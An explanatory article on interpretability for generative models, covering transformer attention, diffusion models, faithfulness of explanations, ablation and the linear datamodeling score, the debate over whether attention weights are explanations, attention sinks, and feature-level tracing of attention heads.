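# Explaining the outputs of language models and image generators through attention, prompting and training data

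## What is there to explain in a generated text or image?

Large language models and image generators produce outputs from a written request, called a prompt. Explaining an output means finding out what it depended on: the wording of the prompt, particular steps of the computation inside the model, chance, or examples in the data from which the model learned. Explainable AI, the field that studies such explanations, grew up around programs that sort inputs into classes. Schneider (2024) points out in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, a survey of the field, that generated outputs are harder to explain. A yes-or-no classifier outputs one bit, while a generated image can contain millions of bits. An explanation therefore usually concerns one feature of an output, such as a city named in an answer or a dog in the corner of a picture.

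### How a transformer writes text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. The model cuts its input into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

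Attention uses three further vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The model computes them by multiplying the position's current vector by three learned matrices. Queries and keys serve for matching. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score for how well the two fit. The value carries the information that moves. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

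softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the number of entries in a query or key. QKᵀ holds the score of every pair of positions. The division by √d keeps the scores moderate: if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the model with almost no signal to learn from. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that each position ends up with a row of attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. If the scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the position receives the three value vectors mixed in those proportions. In a model that writes from left to right, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

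Each layer runs many such operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had stacks of six layers, with eight heads per layer. A head's weights are easy to read, but they can mislead as an explanation because many heads put much of their weight on an attention sink, usually the first token, regardless of its content.

Heads and feed-forward networks add to a position's vector rather than overwriting it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which the components communicate across layers and positions. Because the last vector is a sum, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can split the score of any candidate next token into one contribution from each head and each feed-forward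 network. The split covers only what a component adds directly, so a head whose output matters because a later head uses it may get a contribution near zero.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each token becomes input for all the tokens after it, so one unlikely draw early on can change the rest of an answer.

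The matrices get their contents in training, for which Schneider's survey lists three stages as of 2024. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (or a hidden one) on huge collections of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests with good responses, and alignment tuning uses human judgements of its answers. Developers have since added extensive reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, which has made long chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) a normal part of the output. Anyone asking how training data influenced an output therefore has to specify a stage, since a fact in an answer probably comes from pre-training and the answer's polite tone from a later stage.

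### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. In training, a program takes a real image and adds a little random noise in each of many steps. In the version that Schneider describes, step t shrinks the previous image by a factor of √(1−β) and adds Gaussian noise of variance β, where β is a small number that the developers set for each step. After enough steps only noise remains. The network receives a partly noised image x, the step number t and the caption c, and has to predict the noise ε that went into the image. The denoising loss is the squared error of that prediction,

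‖ε − ε̂(x, t, c)‖²

averaged over images, steps and random noise. Many newer models train on a close relative of this objective, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image.

To generate an image, the model works in reverse, starting from pure noise and removing part of the noise it predicts at each denoising step. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

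A network called a text encoder converts the prompt into one vector per token. In the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely studied family of open models, cross-attention brings these vectors into the image. It uses the formula above, with queries from positions in the image and keys and values from the prompt. Vaswani and colleagues had used the same arrangement to connect the two halves of their translation model. Cross-attention gives a weight for every pair of image position and prompt token, so anyone with the model can map where the token "dog" received weight. Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models use joint attention, in which text tokens and image patches form a single sequence and every position can gather information from every other. The text vectors then change along with the image, and the vector for "dog" in a late layer may hold information from the image.

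Attention alone tends to give images that follow the prompt loosely. Many systems therefore add guidance. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the program exaggerates the difference:

ε̂(empty) + w · (ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(empty))

With w = 1, the empty prompt cancels out. Larger values amplify the changes the prompt makes to the image. How strongly a word affects the image therefore depends partly on w, a setting that is in neither the prompt nor the attention weights.

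The last factor is the seed, the number that fixes the random choices. It determines the starting noise, which strongly affects where things appear in the picture. The same seed, prompt and settings produce the same image again, apart from small differences between machines. A researcher can therefore change one word of the prompt, keep the seed, and compare the two images to see what effect the word has.

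### "Why this output?" is several questions

Suppose a user pastes a company's annual report into a chatbot, asks where the company has its head office, and gets the answer "Lyon". To explain why the model wrote "Lyon" and not "Paris", we need to look at the difference between the logits for the two words and at what changes that difference. A sentence that only makes clear that the company is French may raise both logits by the same amount, in which case it doesn't help explain why the model chose "Lyon" over "Paris".

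Someone else may want to know which part of the report the answer came from. They can test this by deleting the sentence about the head office from the prompt and checking whether the probability of "Lyon" falls. It may not fall if the model had already learned the fact in training. Evidence for that would come from training a second model without the documents that mention the company. An engineer may ask which internal step carried "Lyon" from the report into the answer, which requires switching off or altering individual attention heads while the model runs. All of these people asked "why Lyon?", but an answer to one of them would not satisfy the others.

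Schneider's survey contains an early version of this division, with four sources of explanation: the model, the way developers optimise it, the training data and the prompt. However, Schneider classifies by what one can design or adjust to get explanations, which is a slightly different principle. A request for step-by-step reasoning therefore falls under "prompt", although the reasoning that comes back may not show which words of the prompt mattered. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), a review of 63 articles, distinguishes three targets of explanation: the output, the behaviour of internal representations, and the sources of data and knowledge.

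The same review argues that explanations of generative systems should account for the whole family of outputs a model could produce, rather than a single one, since the same input may give different outputs. This seems too strong. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can compute how likely it was to write a given text, and how removing a sentence from the prompt changes that probability. For an image, one can hold the seed fixed so that chance doesn't affect the comparison. Chance is still part of the explanation, however. If "Lyon" had a probability of 0.40 and "Paris" had 0.35, random sampling is most of the reason the user read one and not the other.

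### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urged researchers to stop conflating two terms from earlier work, "plausible" and "faithful". An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the forecast.

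Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness prove that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

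Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness, or utility, as a third property beside these two, and presents evidence that the properties do not always occur together in practice. She compared explanations that highlight single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases. Phrase pairs did best on most measures, but their scores on one measure of faithfulness traded off against their agreement with the passages that human annotators had marked. In a second study, highlights that scored well for faithfulness were not necessarily good indicators of whether the model had used the text in its prompt.

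Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so it will always fail on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

### Why ablation is the usual test

An explanation of a model's output usually implies that the output would have been different without the factor it identifies. Ablation tests this directly by removing that factor, which may be a sentence in the prompt, an attention head or a set of training examples, and seeing what changes. Nobody can compare the explanation with the model's "true reasons", because those can't be observed.

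Sun describes two standard versions for highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the original answer falls when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency compares the answer's probability under the full prompt with its probability when only the highlighted words remain. If an answer has a probability of 0.90 with the full prompt, 0.30 without the highlighted sentence and 0.85 with that sentence alone, the sentence was both needed and nearly enough.

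Ablation can mislead in two ways. A prompt with words removed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is odd and not because the missing words mattered. Redundancy causes the opposite error. Ferrando and colleagues state the usual rule that a token has no influence if removing it leaves the probability unchanged. If a report names the head office on page 1 and again on page 9, removing either sentence may change nothing, and by this rule neither would have any influence. Only removing both would show the dependence. Ablating one part at a time works well when the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption behind all heat-map explanations but do not endorse it.

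### The linear datamodeling score

For training data, ablation means retraining the model without some of the data. The natural quantity to measure is the leave-one-out effect, the change in an output when the model trains without one example. Measuring this for millions of examples is impractical, so researchers estimate it, for instance with influence functions, and then have to check their estimates. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which has become the standard check.

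A training-data attribution method gives every training example a score for a given output. To test such a method, Park and colleagues draw random, equal-sized subsets of the training data and train a model on each. They predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, then measure the actual output. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, which compares only their order.

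Take a training set of four documents with scores A = 5, B = 3, C = 2 and D = 1, and four ablations that each leave two documents in place:

| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured probability of the output | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| B, D | 4 | 2 | 0.15 | 2 |
| B, C | 5 | 3 | 0.30 | 4 |
| A, D | 6 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 |

The last two are in the wrong order. Their ranks are each off by one, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the rank correlation is 1 − 6·2/(4·(4² − 1)) = 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean the order is perfect, and 0 would mean the two rankings are unrelated.

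The LDS compares only the order of the outputs, so the score in this example would still be 0.8 if the third model had given a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.30. It also predicts each output by adding up the scores of individual documents, so it cannot account for two documents that matter only in combination. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) measures the effect of this second limit. The predictions of one function, fitted to predict a retrained model's output from its training subset, had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the actual outputs. When the function was reduced to one score per group of training examples, as the LDS requires, the correlation was 0.386.

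The other difficulty is that measuring an LDS takes many trained models, 100 to 500 by Park and colleagues' estimate, and training is itself random. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trace the error in a measured LDS to randomness in retraining, randomness in the attribution method and too few subsets. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, retraining on the same subset typically produced 3.43 times as much variance in an output as changing the subset. For the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, the ratio was 0.39. In their formula, which applies to ordinary rather than rank correlation, the measured correlation is the true correlation divided by √(1 + ratio/R), where R is the number of trainings averaged per subset. With the usual five, a method with a true correlation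 of 0.50 would score about 0.39 on the photographs and 0.48 on the text. A modest LDS may thus reflect noise as much as the quality of the method, and scores from different models are hard to compare.

For diffusion models, the "output" in the calculation is the model's denoising loss on an image, not the image itself. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) trained three models on each of 64 random halves of the data and averaged each model's loss on the image over 1,000 timesteps, with three noise samples at each. A high LDS there means that the method predicts how well a retrained model can denoise the image, which is related to, but different from, whether the model would have generated it.

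### What each technique needs

Someone's access to a model determines which of these tests they can run. Schneider describes a range from black-box access, to outputs only, to white-box access, which includes the model's weights (its learned numbers), training data and training procedure. Most leading commercial models allow only black-box access. Many open models come with their weights but not their training data, so outsiders can examine their internals but cannot trace an output to the training documents that influenced it.

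| Technique | Question it answers | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the probabilities of two candidate tokens | Why this word and not that one? | Outputs, with token probabilities |
| Ablating parts of the prompt (context attribution) | Which parts of the prompt did the output depend on? | Outputs only; token probabilities give finer results |
| Asking the model (self-explanation) | What reason does the model give? | Outputs only |
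| Reading and editing the chain of thought | Did the answer depend on the written reasoning? | Outputs, if the provider shows the reasoning and accepts edits to it; otherwise weights |
| Reading attention weights in a language model | From which positions did a head gather information? | Weights |
| Mapping attention between image and prompt | Which prompt token goes with which region of the image? | Weights |
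| Ablating or altering heads and other components | Which internal steps did the output depend on? | Weights |
| Searching the training data for similar items | Which examples resemble the output? | Training data |
| Influence functions and related estimates | Which training examples did the output depend on, by calculation? | Weights and training data |
| Retraining without some examples | Which training examples did the output depend on, by experiment? | Training data, and the computing power to train |

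## Do attention weights show which words mattered to a language model?

Attention weights show only roughly which words mattered to a language model. Anyone with access to a model's internals can colour each word of a prompt by its weight in one row of a head's attention matrix. The colours show how much of each position's value vector went into that head's mix, which may not match how much the output depended on each word. The best-known tests of whether the two match date from 2019 and used models much simpler than today's text generators.

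### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mostly with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer computed a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer used the sum to make a prediction, such as that a film review was negative. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

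The researchers compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient (how fast the prediction changes when the word's input changes slightly) and the effect of deleting the word. The average rank correlation between attention and gradient was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. The gradient and the deletion effect generally agreed better with each other than with attention. When the researchers replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder, in which each vector held information about its own word only, the IMDb correlation between attention and gradient rose to about 0.65.

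Next, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and its word vectors and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the model had put much of its weight on "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the model's score stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find weights that were almost as different as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. They concluded that a heat map can't show that the model reached a verdict because of the highlighted words. There were exceptions, such as when the model recognised diabetes from a patient's hospital notes. Changing the weights did change that verdict, probably because a few words clearly indicated the diagnosis.

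In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They ignored everything before the attention layer and tested only whether its weights ranked the vectors entering it by importance. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews. For each document, they set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. In the main version, which used attention over sentences, removing the top sentence had more effect than removing a random one. In 8 to 12% of documents, only removing the top sentence changed the prediction, but in 84 to 90%, neither removal did. Redundancy between sentences probably explains part of this.

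Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one at a time until the model's decision changed. Removing them in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight usually took fewer removals than following the order of the weights themselves. In every model with an encoder that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In models without such an encoder, the two orders did about equally well. Both papers thus found attention most trustworthy where each vector still represented a single word.

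Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had set these by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. An average IMDb review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so many different weightings will produce the same output.

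They then proposed their own tests. In one, they trained the model with equal weights for all words. On news articles the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention had almost nothing to explain there. In another, they retrained the model with eight random seeds, and for patients without diabetes the weights varied a lot with the seed alone. They also trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. It succeeded, though its weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

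Finally, they tested whether the weights were of use to a simpler network that processes each word on its own. The network combined the words using weights from one of four sources:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
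| Original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The F1 scores show that the original weights are not arbitrary, and that the adversary's weights are a poor substitute on three of the four datasets. This answers part of Jain and Wallace's argument, but the test doesn't establish faithfulness. It measures whether the weights contain useful information about the task. Weights could mark the words that usually indicate diabetes and still misrepresent what the model used for a particular patient.

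### Why this did not settle the matter for text generators

The classifiers had one or two attention layers and made one prediction per text. The smallest version of the text generator GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 rows of attention weights for every new token. Anyone testing whether a heat map is faithful must first decide which rows to use or how to combine them. The tests themselves are also hard to apply to text generators. Serrano and Smith relied on predictions being hard to change, and they warned that in a model with a very large number of possible outputs, almost any alteration might change the top choice. Jain and Wallace left tasks that produce text for future work.

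Even among small models, the results depended on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes an attempt to train Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different attention weights on these tasks. Being able to change attention without changing the output may therefore be partly a feature of easy classification tasks.

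In transformers too, different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). The weights ½, ½, 0 and the weights 0, 0, 1 both give the weighted average (½, ½). In general, when a prompt has clearly more tokens than a value vector has entries (often 64 or 128), some changes to the weights leave the head's output unchanged.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, nevertheless reject earlier formal arguments that attention has no explanatory relevance. They compute an "efficient attention", which isolates the effective components of the attention matrix. They report that in tasks requiring contextual information, efficient attention gives minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output. This result supports a processed form of attention, not the raw weights that people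 usually plot. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study, found no definitive theoretical support for either of the original positions, which both rest mainly on experiments.

### A weight is not a contribution

In a transformer, several operations come between an attention weight and the output. The attention head multiplies each position's value vector, which may be long or short, by that position's weight and adds up the results. A learned matrix, the output projection, then maps this sum into the residual stream and can shrink some directions almost to nothing. The model adds the result to a vector that already holds the current position's own content, so even a large weight may make little difference to the new vector. Later layers can amplify the addition, leave it unused or cancel it.

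A token's contribution to an attention head's output depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight. In an invented example, a head gives the first token of a prompt a weight of 0.70, "Lyon" 0.20 and "office" 0.10. Their value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2.0 and 1.0. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding length gives 0.07 for the first token, 0.40 for "Lyon" and 0.10 for "office", so the first token contributes least despite having the largest weight.

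*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) turns this into a method called norm-based analysis. It replaces the weight α with the length of the vector that the head actually adds for a token,

‖α f(x)‖, with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

where x is the vector at the token's position, W_V and b_V turn it into a value vector, and W_O is the head's part of the output projection. Computing this costs little more than reading the weights, and it removes the most obvious error in a heat map.

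The method still assumes that a longer vector matters more, whatever its direction. If "Lyon" and "office" each added a vector of length 0.40 but in opposite directions, both would score highly even though they would cancel out. A long vector can also raise the logits for "Lyon" and "Paris" equally, and so have no effect on the choice between them. Attention weights have this limitation too, because a head computes them before the model has scored any candidate for the next token. We would have to use the same heat map to explain why the model wrote "Lyon" and why it nearly wrote "Paris". Ferrando and colleagues split a token's score in a way that does take direction into account.

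### Following attention back through the layers

Norm-based analysis, like the raw weights, covers one layer at a time. In higher layers, the vector at the position of "Lyon" also holds information from other words, so a high weight there doesn't necessarily show attention to the word "Lyon" itself. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) gives this as the reason for not treating raw weights as attention to the input words.

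Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), tries to trace the weights back to the input. For each layer, it averages the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix A. It then mixes A with the identity matrix I, to represent the residual path on which a position keeps its own content, and multiplies the results from the last layer L back to the first:

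Ā = ½A + ½I

R = Ā_L · Ā_(L−1) · … · Ā_1

Each row of R sums to 1 and contains each input token's share in one final position. For example, when a two-layer model reads a two-token prompt, the second position might give the first a weight of 0.6 and itself 0.4 in layer 1. Averaging these with the identity matrix gives 0.3 and 0.7. If the layer 2 weights are 0.2 and 0.8, they become 0.1 and 0.9. The first token's share in the second position is then 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.3 = 0.37. This is higher than its raw weight of 0.2 in the last layer because layer 1 had already moved some of its information into the second position.

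A survey, *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), points out that rollout assumes the identities of the input tokens combine linearly from layer to layer, in proportion to the attention weights. Rollout therefore ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. It also treats all heads as equally important and assumes that each position keeps exactly half of its content at every layer, though no real transformer satisfies these assumptions.

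Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from an input token to a later position. Rollout and flow both matched gradients and the effect of blanking out words more closely than raw attention did, and flow was more reliable than rollout. But *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticises the evaluation for relying only on importance measures derived from BERT, the model under study, and for comparing the methods only with raw attention. Its own method combines attention with gradients to produce a separate map for each possible output class. A later method, AT2, learns from ablations how much each head's weights should count.

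Rollout has a further problem in models that write from left to right. The first position can draw only on itself, so it keeps any share that reaches it. Suppose the average head at every layer puts half its weight on the first token. Mixing with the identity matrix halves this to a quarter, so each layer preserves only three quarters of the share belonging to all other tokens. After 12 layers, about 3% (0.75¹²) of that share would be left, and rollout would attribute the other 97% of the output to the first token, whatever that token is.

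### Attention sinks

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first token received 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium, a mid-sized version of GPT-2. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in texts of 64 tokens, 77% of attention heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. The content of the text has little effect, since the figure for LLaMA 3 was still 91% when the input was random tokens. It fell to zero only when the text was a single repeated token, which makes all positions indistinguishable to the model.

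Sinks are the main practical reason a large weight may mean little. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, compared the length of the first token's value vector with that of a typical one from the same head in five open models. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30. The first row of the invented example, with a weight of 0.70 and a length of 0.1, is therefore close to what happens in real models.

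However, multiplying attention weights by the length of the value vector does not always make the sink disappear. Mudarisov and colleagues identified which token most often had the largest product of weight and value length in each head. It was still the first token in about 60% of heads in LLaMA-3.2-1B and about 51% in Gemma-7B. In LLaMA-2-7B, it was neither the first token nor the current one in around 70% of heads.

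Researchers disagree about why sinks arise. Kaul and colleagues attribute them to the softmax and the mask that hides later tokens. The softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, and the mask makes the first token the only one that every position can attend to, so heads learn to put their unneeded weight there. To test this, they trained a small GPT-2 with an extra 1 in the denominator of the softmax, which lets a head give almost no weight to anything. The first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, with no loss of performance. When they let positions attend to all of the first ten tokens, a sink still formed, but on the fifth token.

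Gu and colleagues also find the softmax at least partly responsible, because models of up to 1 billion parameters developed no sinks when they used a kind of attention whose weights need not sum to 1. In their account, the first token attracts weight because its key, though short, points in nearly the same direction as most queries, which adds a constant bonus to its scores. Training settings matter too. In their small models, the share of heads with a sink rose from 15% to 41% with stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's learned numbers towards zero.

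In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced how the attention sink arises in the smallest GPT-2 model. Later positions gave the first position an average weight of 0.563. Erasing the first token's identity barely changed this weight, to 0.561, but giving the first position the position vector of the second cut it to 0.017. The sink in this model therefore depends on a signal for "first position", which the first feed-forward network amplifies. The amplified signal then matches a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query, and removing that constant more than halved the sink. Other models have sinks without some of these components, so the same behaviour must arise in several ways.

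These accounts are partly compatible, since pressure from the softmax could lead different models to different mechanisms. Researchers also disagree about whether a sink does anything, which matters more for explanation. Kaul and colleagues treat heavy attention to the first token as a sign that a head is doing nothing. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's value vector, though short, tends to point slightly away from the other tokens' value vectors (median cosine about −0.1 to −0.2), and they suggest that it subtracts something from the mix of value vectors.

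People who plot attention often drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. This makes the plot easier to read but can make small weights look large. If a head gives 0.90 to the first token, 0.08 to "Lyon" and 0.02 to "office", rescaling turns the last two into 0.80 and 0.20. A head that passes on very little from either word then looks like one that relies heavily on "Lyon".

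### Does raising attention change what a model does?

Dangal and Shakya (2026) extended the dispute to text generators in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They tested whether function words (articles, prepositions and, in their definition, punctuation) help a model carry information across a sentence by attracting attention. They added a fixed amount, up to 2, to every function word's attention score before the softmax, in all layers and heads. Adding 2 raised average attention to function words by 16% in OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

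The effects on the models were small or bad:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect of raising attention to function words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Gain of 1.6 points on average at distances of 10–30 tokens, loss of 0.3 at 40–90; about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm, up to 5 points |

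Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior and does not drive it. They think function words matter because of the information in their vectors, and that increasing the attention on them adds nothing. To support this, they cite another experiment in which inserting commas between content words damaged predictions less than inserting random content words. But the random words went into random places, so position may explain part of the difference.

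The conclusion fits the difference between weights and contributions, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper reports changes in "degradation", which it uses to mean both the fall of attention with distance and worse predictions, and it doesn't specify which one this experiment measured. If the experiment measured the fall of attention, the results are little evidence about the output. The only distance at which Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had risen was five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Even at five tokens the rise was modest, given that adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4.

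Their second argument is that the decline of attention with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B, relative to its level at five tokens. GPT-2 ranked the right name above three distractors in 10% of trials, LLaMA in 58.5% and OPT in 84%. The model that kept the most attention therefore did best, contrary to their argument, although three models of different sizes and designs prove little either way. Their argument is better supported by the results for LLaMA and OPT, which retrieved names more successfully at longer distances, where attention was lower. But a longer distance also meant more space between the competing facts, which may have made the task easier.

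All the models were small by current standards, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and had not been trained to follow instructions. Two seeds are too few to establish that the largest one was harmed. Because every head received the same push, improvements in heads that use function words could have offset damage in heads that don't.

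## Can we tell why an attention head looks where it does?

Researchers can often explain why an attention head gave a large weight to one token in a particular text, but they have had less success finding rules that predict what the same head will do in other texts. Much of the evidence comes from the AI company Anthropic, which examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models from 2024.

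### The two halves of a head

A head's four learned matrices work in pairs. Leaving out the scaling by √d and any adjustment for position, they amount to

score = x_q W_QK x_kᵀ, with W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

addition = α x_k W_OV, with W_OV = W_V W_O

where x_q is the vector at the position that gathers information, x_k is the vector at a position it may gather from, and α is the attention weight. The query-key part, W_QK, determines where the head attends. The output-value part, W_OV, determines what it copies from there. Two heads can therefore attend to the same word and pass on different information about it.

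Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before, need both parts. In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head at the second "Aunt" attends to "Sally" and raises its logit. This works only if the vector at "Sally" already contains the information that "Aunt" came just before it. A head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, adds that information. The query from the second "Aunt" then matches the key at "Sally", and the output-value part copies the name. Induction heads work even on random tokens, as long as the sequence repeats.

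### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The vectors at both positions hold many kinds of information at once, so we can't tell from a high score alone which kinds produced the match. To find out, researchers split each vector into features, which are directions that tend to be active when something recognisable is present, such as the name of an aunt. They usually get these features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions, chosen from a list that can run to millions. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

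The score is linear in each of the two vectors, so splitting both vectors also splits the score:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ W_QK fⱼᵀ) + terms for bias and error

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature fᵢ at the query position and bⱼ the strength of feature fⱼ at the key position. In an invented example, a feature for "place name expected" has strength 2 at the end of "The head office is in", and the word "Lyon" has a "city" feature of strength 3 and a "France" feature of strength 1. If W_QK gives a value of 0.5 to the pairing with "city" and −0.2 to the pairing with "France", they contribute 2 · 3 · 0.5 = 3.0 and 2 · 1 · (−0.2) = −0.4 to the score. The head attends to "Lyon" because it is a city, while the "France" feature slightly lowers the score. The terms add up exactly to the score only because they include the error, which is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

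### Putting attention into attribution graphs

An attribution graph diagrams how a model arrived at one output token for one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), arrows between features show how strongly each one raised or lowered another. To make these effects add up, the researchers held every attention weight fixed at its value for that prompt. Their graphs therefore traced what information moved between positions but not why it moved. For the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph showed only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier in the text.

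Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part in two steps. They first divided each arrow between positions among the heads that carried it. For a source feature s and a target feature t, a head's share is

a_s · a_t · (f_s W_OV f_tᵀ) · α

so it depends on how strong the two features are, how well the output-value part turns one into the other, and how much the head attended. For the heads with the largest shares, they then split the attention score into feature pairs. The first step is practical only if the graph has features at every layer, because the number of routes through successive heads otherwise grows exponentially. The price is that arrows through the feed-forward networks may hold only for the prompt at hand.

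On the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads combined a preference for any name with a preference for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped writing "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to suppress the features in roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads took over when the first ones stopped attending. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

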